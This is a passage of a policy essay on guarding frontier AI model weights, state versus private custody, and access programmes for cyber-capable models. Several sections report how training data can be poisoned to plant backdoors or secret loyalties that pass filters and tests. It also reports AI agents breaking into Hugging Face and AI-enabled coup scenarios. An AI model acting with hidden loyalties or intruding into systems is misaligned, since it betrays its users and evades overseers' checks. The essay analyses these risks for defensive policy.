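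Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others, who could withdraw if they objected. The partnership would start with a pilot and, if that went well, absorb the remaining private projects.

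Aschenbrenner imagines a similar joint venture, in which developers work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. They could sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

Belfield ranks a purely national project first for security, an allied one second and a private one last. He ranks a private project first for feasibility and an allied one last. Both rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

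He considers full nationalisation very unlikely, because the government would have to buy the companies at market price or fight them over expropriation. Anthropic alone was worth more than $900 billion in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The government could gain much the same control without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct scarce computing power to a state project. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, although the developers would remain private. A minority shareholding would give the government far less control, because it would not put the government in charge of guarding the weights. Trump has favoured taking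 stakes in AI companies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that states rarely need to own the technologies they depend on. Armies rely on electricity, for example, but the government only buys it. The comparison is weak on theft, because a thief can copy a model but not a power grid.

### What the US government did in 2026

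In 2026 the US government intervened forcefully in who could use frontier models and for what, but did little to guard the weights.

The first major dispute was about military use. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove these restrictions. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", according to an unsigned compilation, *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). The compilation also describes Claude as the only AI system then running on the military's classified networks. Anthropic sued. RUSI reported that in June, after a meeting with company leaders at the G7 summit, Trump said the company was no longer a threat to national security.

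The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of use, so even perfect security for its copy of Claude would not have prevented it. Under a partnership or public ownership, the government would set those terms. Supporters of state custody see this as proper democratic control over a weapon, while critics may object that the government could then allow the two uses Anthropic was trying to prevent.

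The dispute in June was about foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days after the release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

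Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

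The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology.

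These powers probably do not cover ordinary use of a model. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that customers might use the answers for distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the country as an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct its source code.

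For those 18 days, the government controlled who could use the models while Anthropic held the weights and paid to guard them. The order did not require Anthropic to delete spare copies, isolate a server or vet anyone. It came closest to protecting the weights by excluding foreign employees, which would have reduced the number of insiders who could steal them. The legal case for this exclusion was also the strongest, because giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, according to the essay. But excluding people by nationality would not stop an American employee working for a foreign government.

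When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry security standard, which might eventually cover the weights.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton would be an obvious person to organise state protection because he oversees the agencies most likely to know about foreign operations against developers. But the group's announced task is to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that the announcement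 did not specify what authority the group would have. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Clayton has called AI "a national security issue" but rejected a pause in development.

### States lose secrets too

In 2016 a software engineer at the CIA stole hacking tools from the agency unit that built them. WikiLeaks began publishing documents from the theft in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA task force concluded that the engineer had taken up to 34 terabytes of data. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the unit lacked effective controls on removable drives, and that the agency had not noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. It acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might never have known.

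The unit had vetted staff, secure buildings and legal backing, but neglected precautions that any company could take. The Manhattan Project also leaked. Belfield names Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, as perhaps the most important of several spies who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Supporters can reply that a company facing the same spies would probably have done worse. That may be true, but neither case shows it. Both cases do show that a government's powers protect a secret only if the agency holding it uses them, and that insiders would still be a danger if the state held the weights.

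### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

State custody would also make such neglect harder to discover. Under RAND's proposal for mandatory standards, government hackers would test a private developer's defences. If the government held the weights, it would be testing its own defences, and officials could classify the results.

Secrecy can lead to bad decisions as well as bad security. Belfield blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared they had fallen behind the Soviet Union. In June, Anthropic could publicly dispute the government's claim about Fable and test other companies' models to support its case. Staff of a classified project could not have done so. The government was already becoming more secretive. That month it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy.

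Belfield suggests strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from Congress and the vice president. Their proposals would help, but would still leave scrutiny to the few people with clearance.

### How rivals and allies might react

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats advanced AI as a matter of national security, but warns that if a state tries to dominate it, rivals may sabotage the effort. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Lawfare that a Manhattan Project was not a robust strategy because the United States could not assume a substantial lead.

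A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post about the paper, doubted that cyberattacks could disable AI development for more than days or weeks, partly because there were dozens of major data-centre campuses. A state project that concentrated training at one site would protect the weights better against theft, but it would weaken this defence against sabotage by giving attackers a clearer target.

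A rival might fear a private project too, especially if the host government could take it over quickly. But a secret national project would probably look more like preparation for an attack. Belfield thinks an allied partnership would be less threatening, because it would be hard to secretly persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely.

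Allies may also respond by building their own models. RUSI argues that the June order, which cut off allied users overnight, strengthened the case in Europe for independence from American AI. If more countries develop frontier models, there will be more sets of weights to guard, and the US government will control none of the new ones.

### One custodian instead of several

Merging the leading projects would leave thieves with fewer targets. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is stolen is about 41 per cent. A single custodian with the same defences would face a 10 per cent chance, and a state might be able to reduce that further.

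However, a theft from the single custodian could be much worse. The merged project would combine the methods of all five companies, so one spy could take what would now require several. The five companies also use different software, suppliers and security teams, so a flaw in one may not exist in the others, and a single custodian would lose that variety. A government that controlled every frontier model would also have more power to misuse them.

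## The case against leaving dangerous capabilities with a few firms

A government that controlled every frontier model could misuse them, and so could a company. Some critics therefore consider the present arrangement dangerous even if nobody steals a model's weights. They worry that a few executives decide who gets abilities that others need for their own defence, and that a small group could use those abilities to seize or keep power. They also worry that one company's failure would harm everyone who relies on it, and that governments and customers are coming to depend on suppliers they cannot replace. These dangers need separate answers because a measure that reduces one may not reduce another.

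### Who was allowed to use Mythos and Astra's hacking functions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that could use it to look for flaws in important software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this kind of arrangement differential access, which is meant to give defenders a head start on attackers.

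In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to decide whose software to repair first, though it favours large suppliers. Outsiders could not check how Anthropic had applied this criterion because the company declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported.

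OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it kept Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing programme for security work, and that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, she reported, so the company that decides who can be trusted with these functions also wants to sell them.

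Both developers now publish rules for admission. The table summarises Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the rules for OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak.

| Access level | Who can apply | What members can do | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigate attacks, analyse malicious software, confirm flaws | Proof of identity, a description of their security work, basic account security |
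| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Break into systems with the owner's permission, write attack tools | Background checks, controlled devices, evidence of expertise |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test systems such as power grids and flight software | Authority to test such systems, and a review that involves the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Do defensive work with fewer refusals on several models, but not on Astra | Identity checks; individuals also need a hardware security key |
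| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Do authorised offensive testing with fewer refusals on Astra; use specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

These rules are much fairer than a hand-picked list. A freelance researcher can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer from Anthropic within about two days. But the developers still judge the applications. If Anthropic rejects someone, they can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges that application too. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is vague enough to justify almost any decision.

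The developers also influence who can compete in the security business. Anthropic requires security firms to get separate approval for each product or service that uses these abilities for customers, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers query the model directly. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using the programme on customers' behalf and directs them to a separate partner scheme.

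Executives made some of these choices under government pressure. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration forced the companies to limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of releasing them. But Anthropic had already decided who could use Mythos when it first restricted the model, two months before the government's June order.

### What defenders gained and what they still lacked

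By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In early tests, Anthropic had used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6-Cyber model had identified more than 400 flaws in the core of one well-known operating system.

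These counts come from the developers themselves. A flaw also stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Wider access to Mythos would therefore have improved security less than one might expect from the number of discoveries, at least until more people could write and install fixes.

Organisations outside the programme also benefit. A hospital that runs Linux receives the repaired version without using Mythos, though it gets no such help with its custom software. To reach more organisations, Anthropic announced plans in August to build Mythos into security tools that defenders already use (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It has also committed up to $15 million to help American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic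 launches $15M cyber defense program*. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 groups had Mythos in June.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how depending on other companies' models can hinder a defender. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the real attack commands it had to submit, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

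The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents. A leading developer had therefore caused an emergency, and the safeguards on leading models then made it harder to handle. Hugging Face still said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The experience better supports vetting defenders in advance, because the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and even a two-day wait for approval would have been too long.

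OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model in August, after many defenders had met high refusal rates on models from several developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue members would get Astra's advanced cyber functions after the first testers did, but its later rules still give members only the ordinary version with full safeguards.

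### How a small group could use AI to take power

Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems more capable than people could remove the need for this cooperation.

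A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that were secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that passed every security test and later carried out a coup. A few people could also keep superhuman AI abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

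Concentration matters most in the last of these cases. A conspirator at one of five developers with equally capable models would face opponents with comparable tools, but if one developer were far ahead, its leaders would face no such opponents. Programmes such as Glasswing reduce this advantage somewhat by letting others use a restricted model, but the developer's own staff always have it first.

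Nobody has attempted anything like this with AI, and the scenarios depend on systems that could run much of an army or a government. A developer also has no police, and the authorities could arrest its executives. The threat would be greater if a company's leaders conspired with officials, or if officials controlled the models themselves. Having several private developers can therefore be a safeguard, as when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

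Davidson and his co-authors therefore want to divide control rather than transfer it. They recommend that AI projects share their most capable systems with several parties, enforce rules against misuse and check for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

People can also entrench their power without a coup. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a chief executive could use a model to automate campaigns that influence public debate and government policy. This would require much less capable AI than a coup would, and might be legal.

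### A model with a hidden master

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency in a model to serve someone other than its users and official owner. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as the worst form of tampering. The simplest form is sabotage, which makes a model less capable and shows up in ordinary performance tests. A political bias is also fairly easy to find, because testers can ask the model many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on American government software.

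A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work out for itself, without a trigger, how to help whoever it secretly served in each situation, and would hide this from testers. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and independence to do this, but future ones may soon have both. As far as anyone knows, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no secret loyalty, but their ability to plan a long attack makes it less reassuring that current models still fall short.

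Tampering of this kind usually starts with the training data. A model first learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it public, so an outsider can plant text online and hope that the developer collects it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. That text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). Those models are small by current standards, so the experiment raises concern about frontier models but did not test them.

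An insider has a better chance of corrupting a model than an outsider, who cannot be sure that his text will get past the developer's filters. This is because after the first stage of training, the developer trains the model on a smaller, mostly private set of examples. An engineer could add a few hundred examples in which the model helps everyone properly except people investigating the company, who get subtly misleading answers. He could study the filters and write examples that pass them. Training would then adjust the weights slightly towards this behaviour, leaving no line of code that a reviewer could read and delete. The model would pass its tests unless the testers posed as investigators.

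Checking the training examples may not be enough either. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack, Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the altered behaviour looked like, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model learned both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither.

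Keeping the weights confidential does little to prevent tampering with the model. Defences against theft mostly look for data leaving the company, so they may miss poisoned data coming in. An attacker who plants text on the public internet does not need to enter the developer's network, and an engineer who works on training already has permission to change the model. Executives are even harder to stop. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it.

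Strict limits on access and logs that nobody can alter help against both theft and tampering. A developer can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal if someone later swapped them for a doctored version. But if someone had poisoned the training data before the fingerprint was computed, it would match the poisoned model.

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders, including company executives, somewhat less likely. A model's hidden loyalty could therefore serve the Chinese government as easily as the chief executive of a Californian AI company.

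### When one company fails

Banerjee and Aarne also imagine an attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of one popular coding model, which then adds subtle flaws to American software. The flaws are rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the model for nine months before the developer discovers the problem, and nobody can tell which code is safe. The spies need to alter only one model, rather than attack thousands of programs separately.

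The June suspension of Fable and Mythos was a much milder failure. Cybersecurity and technology companies were frustrated to lose both models without warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). But they knew at once that the models were gone and could look for others, whereas people who don't know their model has been tampered with have no reason to switch.

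Buying from several developers protects a customer well against an outage or a government order aimed at one company. It protects less well against poisoned public text, because developers collect much of the same material, so several models could learn the same hidden behaviour.

### What allied governments said

European officials had little say over Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model in April, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute already had. Claudia Plattner, who heads the German agency, said the possible sale of such powerful tools had profound implications for national and European sovereignty. The AI researcher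 Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks.

Others worried about their banks. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get Mythos so that they could compete fairly and the model would be less open to misuse, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. JPMorganChase had had access from the start. In May, European finance ministers also pressed for access for European companies, according to Reporter.gr's Greek report *ΕΕ*, which relayed the news from Bloomberg.

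Anthropic then made a formal offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, called the offer especially important for understanding the dangers. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reported that the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see through Mythos. An agency that lets an outside model search its software for weaknesses may also reveal them to the model's developer.

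The American order in June then cut ENISA off, while Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the earlier preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). When Washington relaxed the order, certain American organisations got Mythos back first (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), after what Euronews described as a three-month delay (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). A more generous company would have solved only part of the problem, because the US government's choices caused the rest of Europe's exclusion.

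Some countries are looking for replacements. RUSI notes that a British group including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump's Ban of Anthropic's New AI Models* quotes a letter in which security experts wrote that open Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones by June. A country that uses an open Chinese model depends on its developer for future versions, but nobody can take away the version it has already downloaded.

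### Open weights as a check on power

Publishing a model's weights would address several of these complaints. An executive cannot close an account on a model that runs on the user's own computers, and a foreign government cannot make the developer switch it off. A defender can submit real attack code to it without asking permission, as Hugging Face did.

After that incident, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition and called them "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. The administration was meanwhile weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind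 internal breach* (2026).

However, open weights limit the power of large companies less than they seem to. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than a university with a hundred, so equal access to the weights does not give everyone equal power. Outsiders can examine a published model for hidden loyalties, but they cannot tell from the weights which data it was trained on. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model that Pliny tampered with.

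The main objection to sharing the weights is that every extra holder is another target. Suppose a developer gave copies to ten allied governments and five universities so that no single organisation controlled the model. A spy could then choose among sixteen organisations, each with its own staff, suppliers and buildings, and a copy stolen from the most careless would be as useful as the original. The developer would also have to trust the other fifteen not to misuse the model.

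Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including the terrorists and foreign intelligence services that security is supposed to keep out. As with stolen weights, the safeguards no longer hold, and nobody can recall the copies if the developer later discovers a dangerous ability. A developer that instead restricts a model too much can correct the mistake by admitting more users the next day.

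This objection is very strong for a model like Mythos in April, when it could find thousands of unrepaired flaws. It gets weaker as defenders repair them, or if another company publishes an equally capable model. Developers could therefore keep a model closed while defenders work and publish it later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for similar reasons. But a delay would leave the newest abilities with a few people when they would be most useful for seizing power.

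The objection also applies much less to sharing the use of a model. Glasswing's partners used Mythos through Anthropic or large cloud providers, so admitting 200 organisations did not require 200 copies of the weights, though it did create more ways to reach the model. Anthropic investigated reports that a small group had gained access through an outside vendor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*, and found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. A developer can shut down a misused account, which makes controlled access a much safer way to share a dangerous ability than distributing the weights.

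### Should public bodies decide who gets access?

RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse there is for people who are denied access. A law could require a developer to publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals to an independent body. Developers could still protect sensitive details, and a small security company's access would no longer depend entirely on the judgement of a developer that may also supply its competitors.

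The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office powers to evaluate models, but those powers do not entitle a hospital or a bank to use them. In the United States, officials help review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access, but the public cannot see how they decide. RUSI prefers the EU's system because anyone can read its legal basis.

Public rules could also make exclusion worse. A national government would put its own hospitals and agencies first, as the US government did with American organisations in June. An international body could treat allies more evenly, though governments would have to agree on whom to trust. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over such work.

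RUSI argues that a common standard, published and applied to all developers, would also make it harder for officials to pressure one company at a time. Without one, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and a company that fears losing contracts has little power to refuse an unreasonable request.

### Checks inside and outside the company

A developer can reduce the risk of tampering by dividing authority among its staff. One group could choose the training data, another approve changes to the model and a third control the logs, with nobody able to overrule all three. These measures would also hinder a spy who had recruited a single employee. They would cost little compared with military-level security, but they would fail if the staff conspired or all owed their jobs to the executive they were supposed to restrain. They also would not help a bank in Frankfurt that could not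 get access to Mythos.

Outside auditors are harder for an executive to control. They could trace where the training data came from, try to provoke hidden behaviour and examine the weights for signs of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these methods underdeveloped, so for now an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed careful procedures but not that a model had no hidden loyalty.

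They propose a more direct test, in which the government arranges for private security companies to try to poison frontier models while intelligence agencies attack the systems that train them. A developer that missed the testers' poison would probably miss a real attacker's too. Passing would be weaker evidence of security, since a foreign service might use a method the testers had not thought of. The testing would be voluntary, like the security guidance they want NIST to write, although they doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough work on integrity.

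### More competitors or more suppliers?

Competition policy could prevent one company from gaining a decisive lead. Authorities could block mergers between developers or challenge exclusive deals for chips and data centres. They could also examine whether access programmes give established security companies an unfair advantage. Two of Glasswing's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that did not have access to Mythos.

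More developers at the frontier would mean more weights to guard and more pressure to release models quickly. Competition cases also tend to take years, while one developer's lead over another may last only months. Lower prices or fairer contracts would not stop an executive from tampering with a model.

Spreading government purchases across several developers looks more practical. An army that bought AI from three independent developers could compare the systems' answers and keep working if one failed, and a hidden loyalty in one would not control the others. Several frontier developers already exist, so this would require no new ones. The army would have to keep the systems separate, though, and make sure that no supplier had trained its model on another's outputs, because a model trained that way can pick up some of the other's hidden tendencies along with its abilities.

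### Locking a company down and keeping it open to scrutiny

The strictest measures against theft reduce the number of people who can see a developer's most sensitive work. That leaves fewer employees who might sell the model to a foreign government, but also fewer who might notice an executive tampering with it. If 300 engineers can see the training data, one of them may find a strange set of examples and ask about it. That is less likely if only five can see it and the chief executive chose all five.

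A developer can ease this conflict by letting people inspect a model without letting them copy it. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, run tests on its computers and publish their conclusions without taking away the weights or sensitive data. An outside body could hold a copy of the access logs so that no spy or executive could erase evidence of their access. Employees in one compartment could have a protected way to report concerns to someone outside the company with clearance to hear them.

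These arrangements would still require giving access to people the developer did not choose, and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them. An auditor who can examine enough of the training process to find a hidden loyalty will also learn much of what a rival would want to steal. Auditors would therefore need the same vetting and supervision as the engineers whose work they check.

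## Whether a private firm can keep out a state's intelligence service

Supporters of state custody think no company can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that badly wants them. Everyone who would leave the weights with developers, with or without a legal standard, has to hope that a company can, at least with some help.

RAND's 2026 list of measures for SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and a competent company could probably implement it within about a year. A draft standard for SL5, also from 2026, is meant to stop the most determined efforts of the most capable states. No company could fully meet that standard today, because it requires chips that nobody yet sells and may require background checks that only a government can make.

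### Keeping out criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 security controls. The researchers adapted them from a NIST catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. The controls address 31 routes that RAND considers highly feasible for an attacker trying to reach the weights. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

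A control can be as small as a rule about who may approve a new account, so 262 is less daunting than it sounds. NIST's catalogue and a checklist in a separate tool from RAND show what controls of this kind involve:

- Keep the weights on secure servers, never on employees' own machines, and cut those servers off from outside systems. If an engineer then loses a laptop, the company has lost a laptop and not a model.
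- Require two people to approve any sensitive operation, such as copying the weights. The catalogue suggests rotating this duty so that colleagues find it harder to collude.
- Let a machine run only the programs on an approved list. If an intruder manages to install spyware, the machine refuses to start it.
- Watch how much data leaves the network, and test the alarm. The company's own testers can try to send out a large, harmless file and see whether anyone notices.
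- Have security staff, lawyers and the personnel department compare what they know about possible insiders. The catalogue cites evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede such crimes.

In 2024 RAND listed several urgent security measures for developers and judged most of them feasible. Its later study of algorithmic insights found that the measures for the lower security levels are close to ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". RAND had not inspected the companies to confirm this.

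SL3 is not meant to stop states. It is also not meant to stop an employee who steals weights for a foreign intelligence service that gives him tools, money and expert advice, because he is then part of a state operation. A developer could put all 262 controls in place without promising protection against China.

The controls would still make spying harder. If a former contractor's password still works, a foreign service can use it with almost no effort. If the developer has closed such easy routes, the service has to risk exposing a secret technique that it may have been saving for another target. Some services would decide that a particular model was not worth it. The most capable states run enough operations to try repeatedly, but they also have many other targets.

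### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, with the caveat that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

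The current version, 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It assumes the strongest class of attacker on RAND's scale.

| Group of measures | What the draft requires | What a company may be unable to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to the outside world; weights in separate enclaves; a physical limit on outgoing data | Links between distant sites that a state cannot break |
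| Buildings | Shielded rooms that follow US intelligence standards, with double-door entrances and alarms | Independent accreditation |
| Machines | Chips that resist tampering, run only approved code and lock out the computer they are attached to | The chips |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two authorised people always present where the weights are accessible | Government background checks |
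| Supplies and data | Inspection of parts and suppliers; quarantine for all data from outside | Reliable detection of poisoned data |

The limit on outgoing data should work even if the thief is already inside, because a model's weights are very large and its answers are small. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, but it would take 185 days if hardware on the only way out limited traffic to one megabit per second. That connection could still carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about 500 copies of the model to write at 50 tokens a second each. This would be enough for a research department, but not for a service with millions of customers.

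The draft leaves developers to calculate the limit from the size of the model and how long an attacker would be willing to wait. It warns that the method fails if the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out, so a small model with dangerous abilities would need some other protection.

The air gap (the absence of any outside connection) also means that the public could not use a model at SL5. The task force mainly has in mind a developer whose models are most valuable inside the company, because they do AI research. Such a developer could keep its best model behind the air gap and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres. The draft therefore avoids the problem of protecting a connected model, which RAND considered infeasible in 2024, by disconnecting the model.

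### What SL5 would do to research

The draft doesn't estimate the financial cost, but the inconvenience is easier to see. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives a strange answer might now open a programming session on a machine that holds the model, try a few lines of code, look at the result and try again, perhaps 20 times in an afternoon. The draft bans interactive sessions near the weights, so she would have to write the code elsewhere, and the company would have to test it and approve it with a digital signature before it could run. If each attempt took two hours, 20 attempts would take a full working week.

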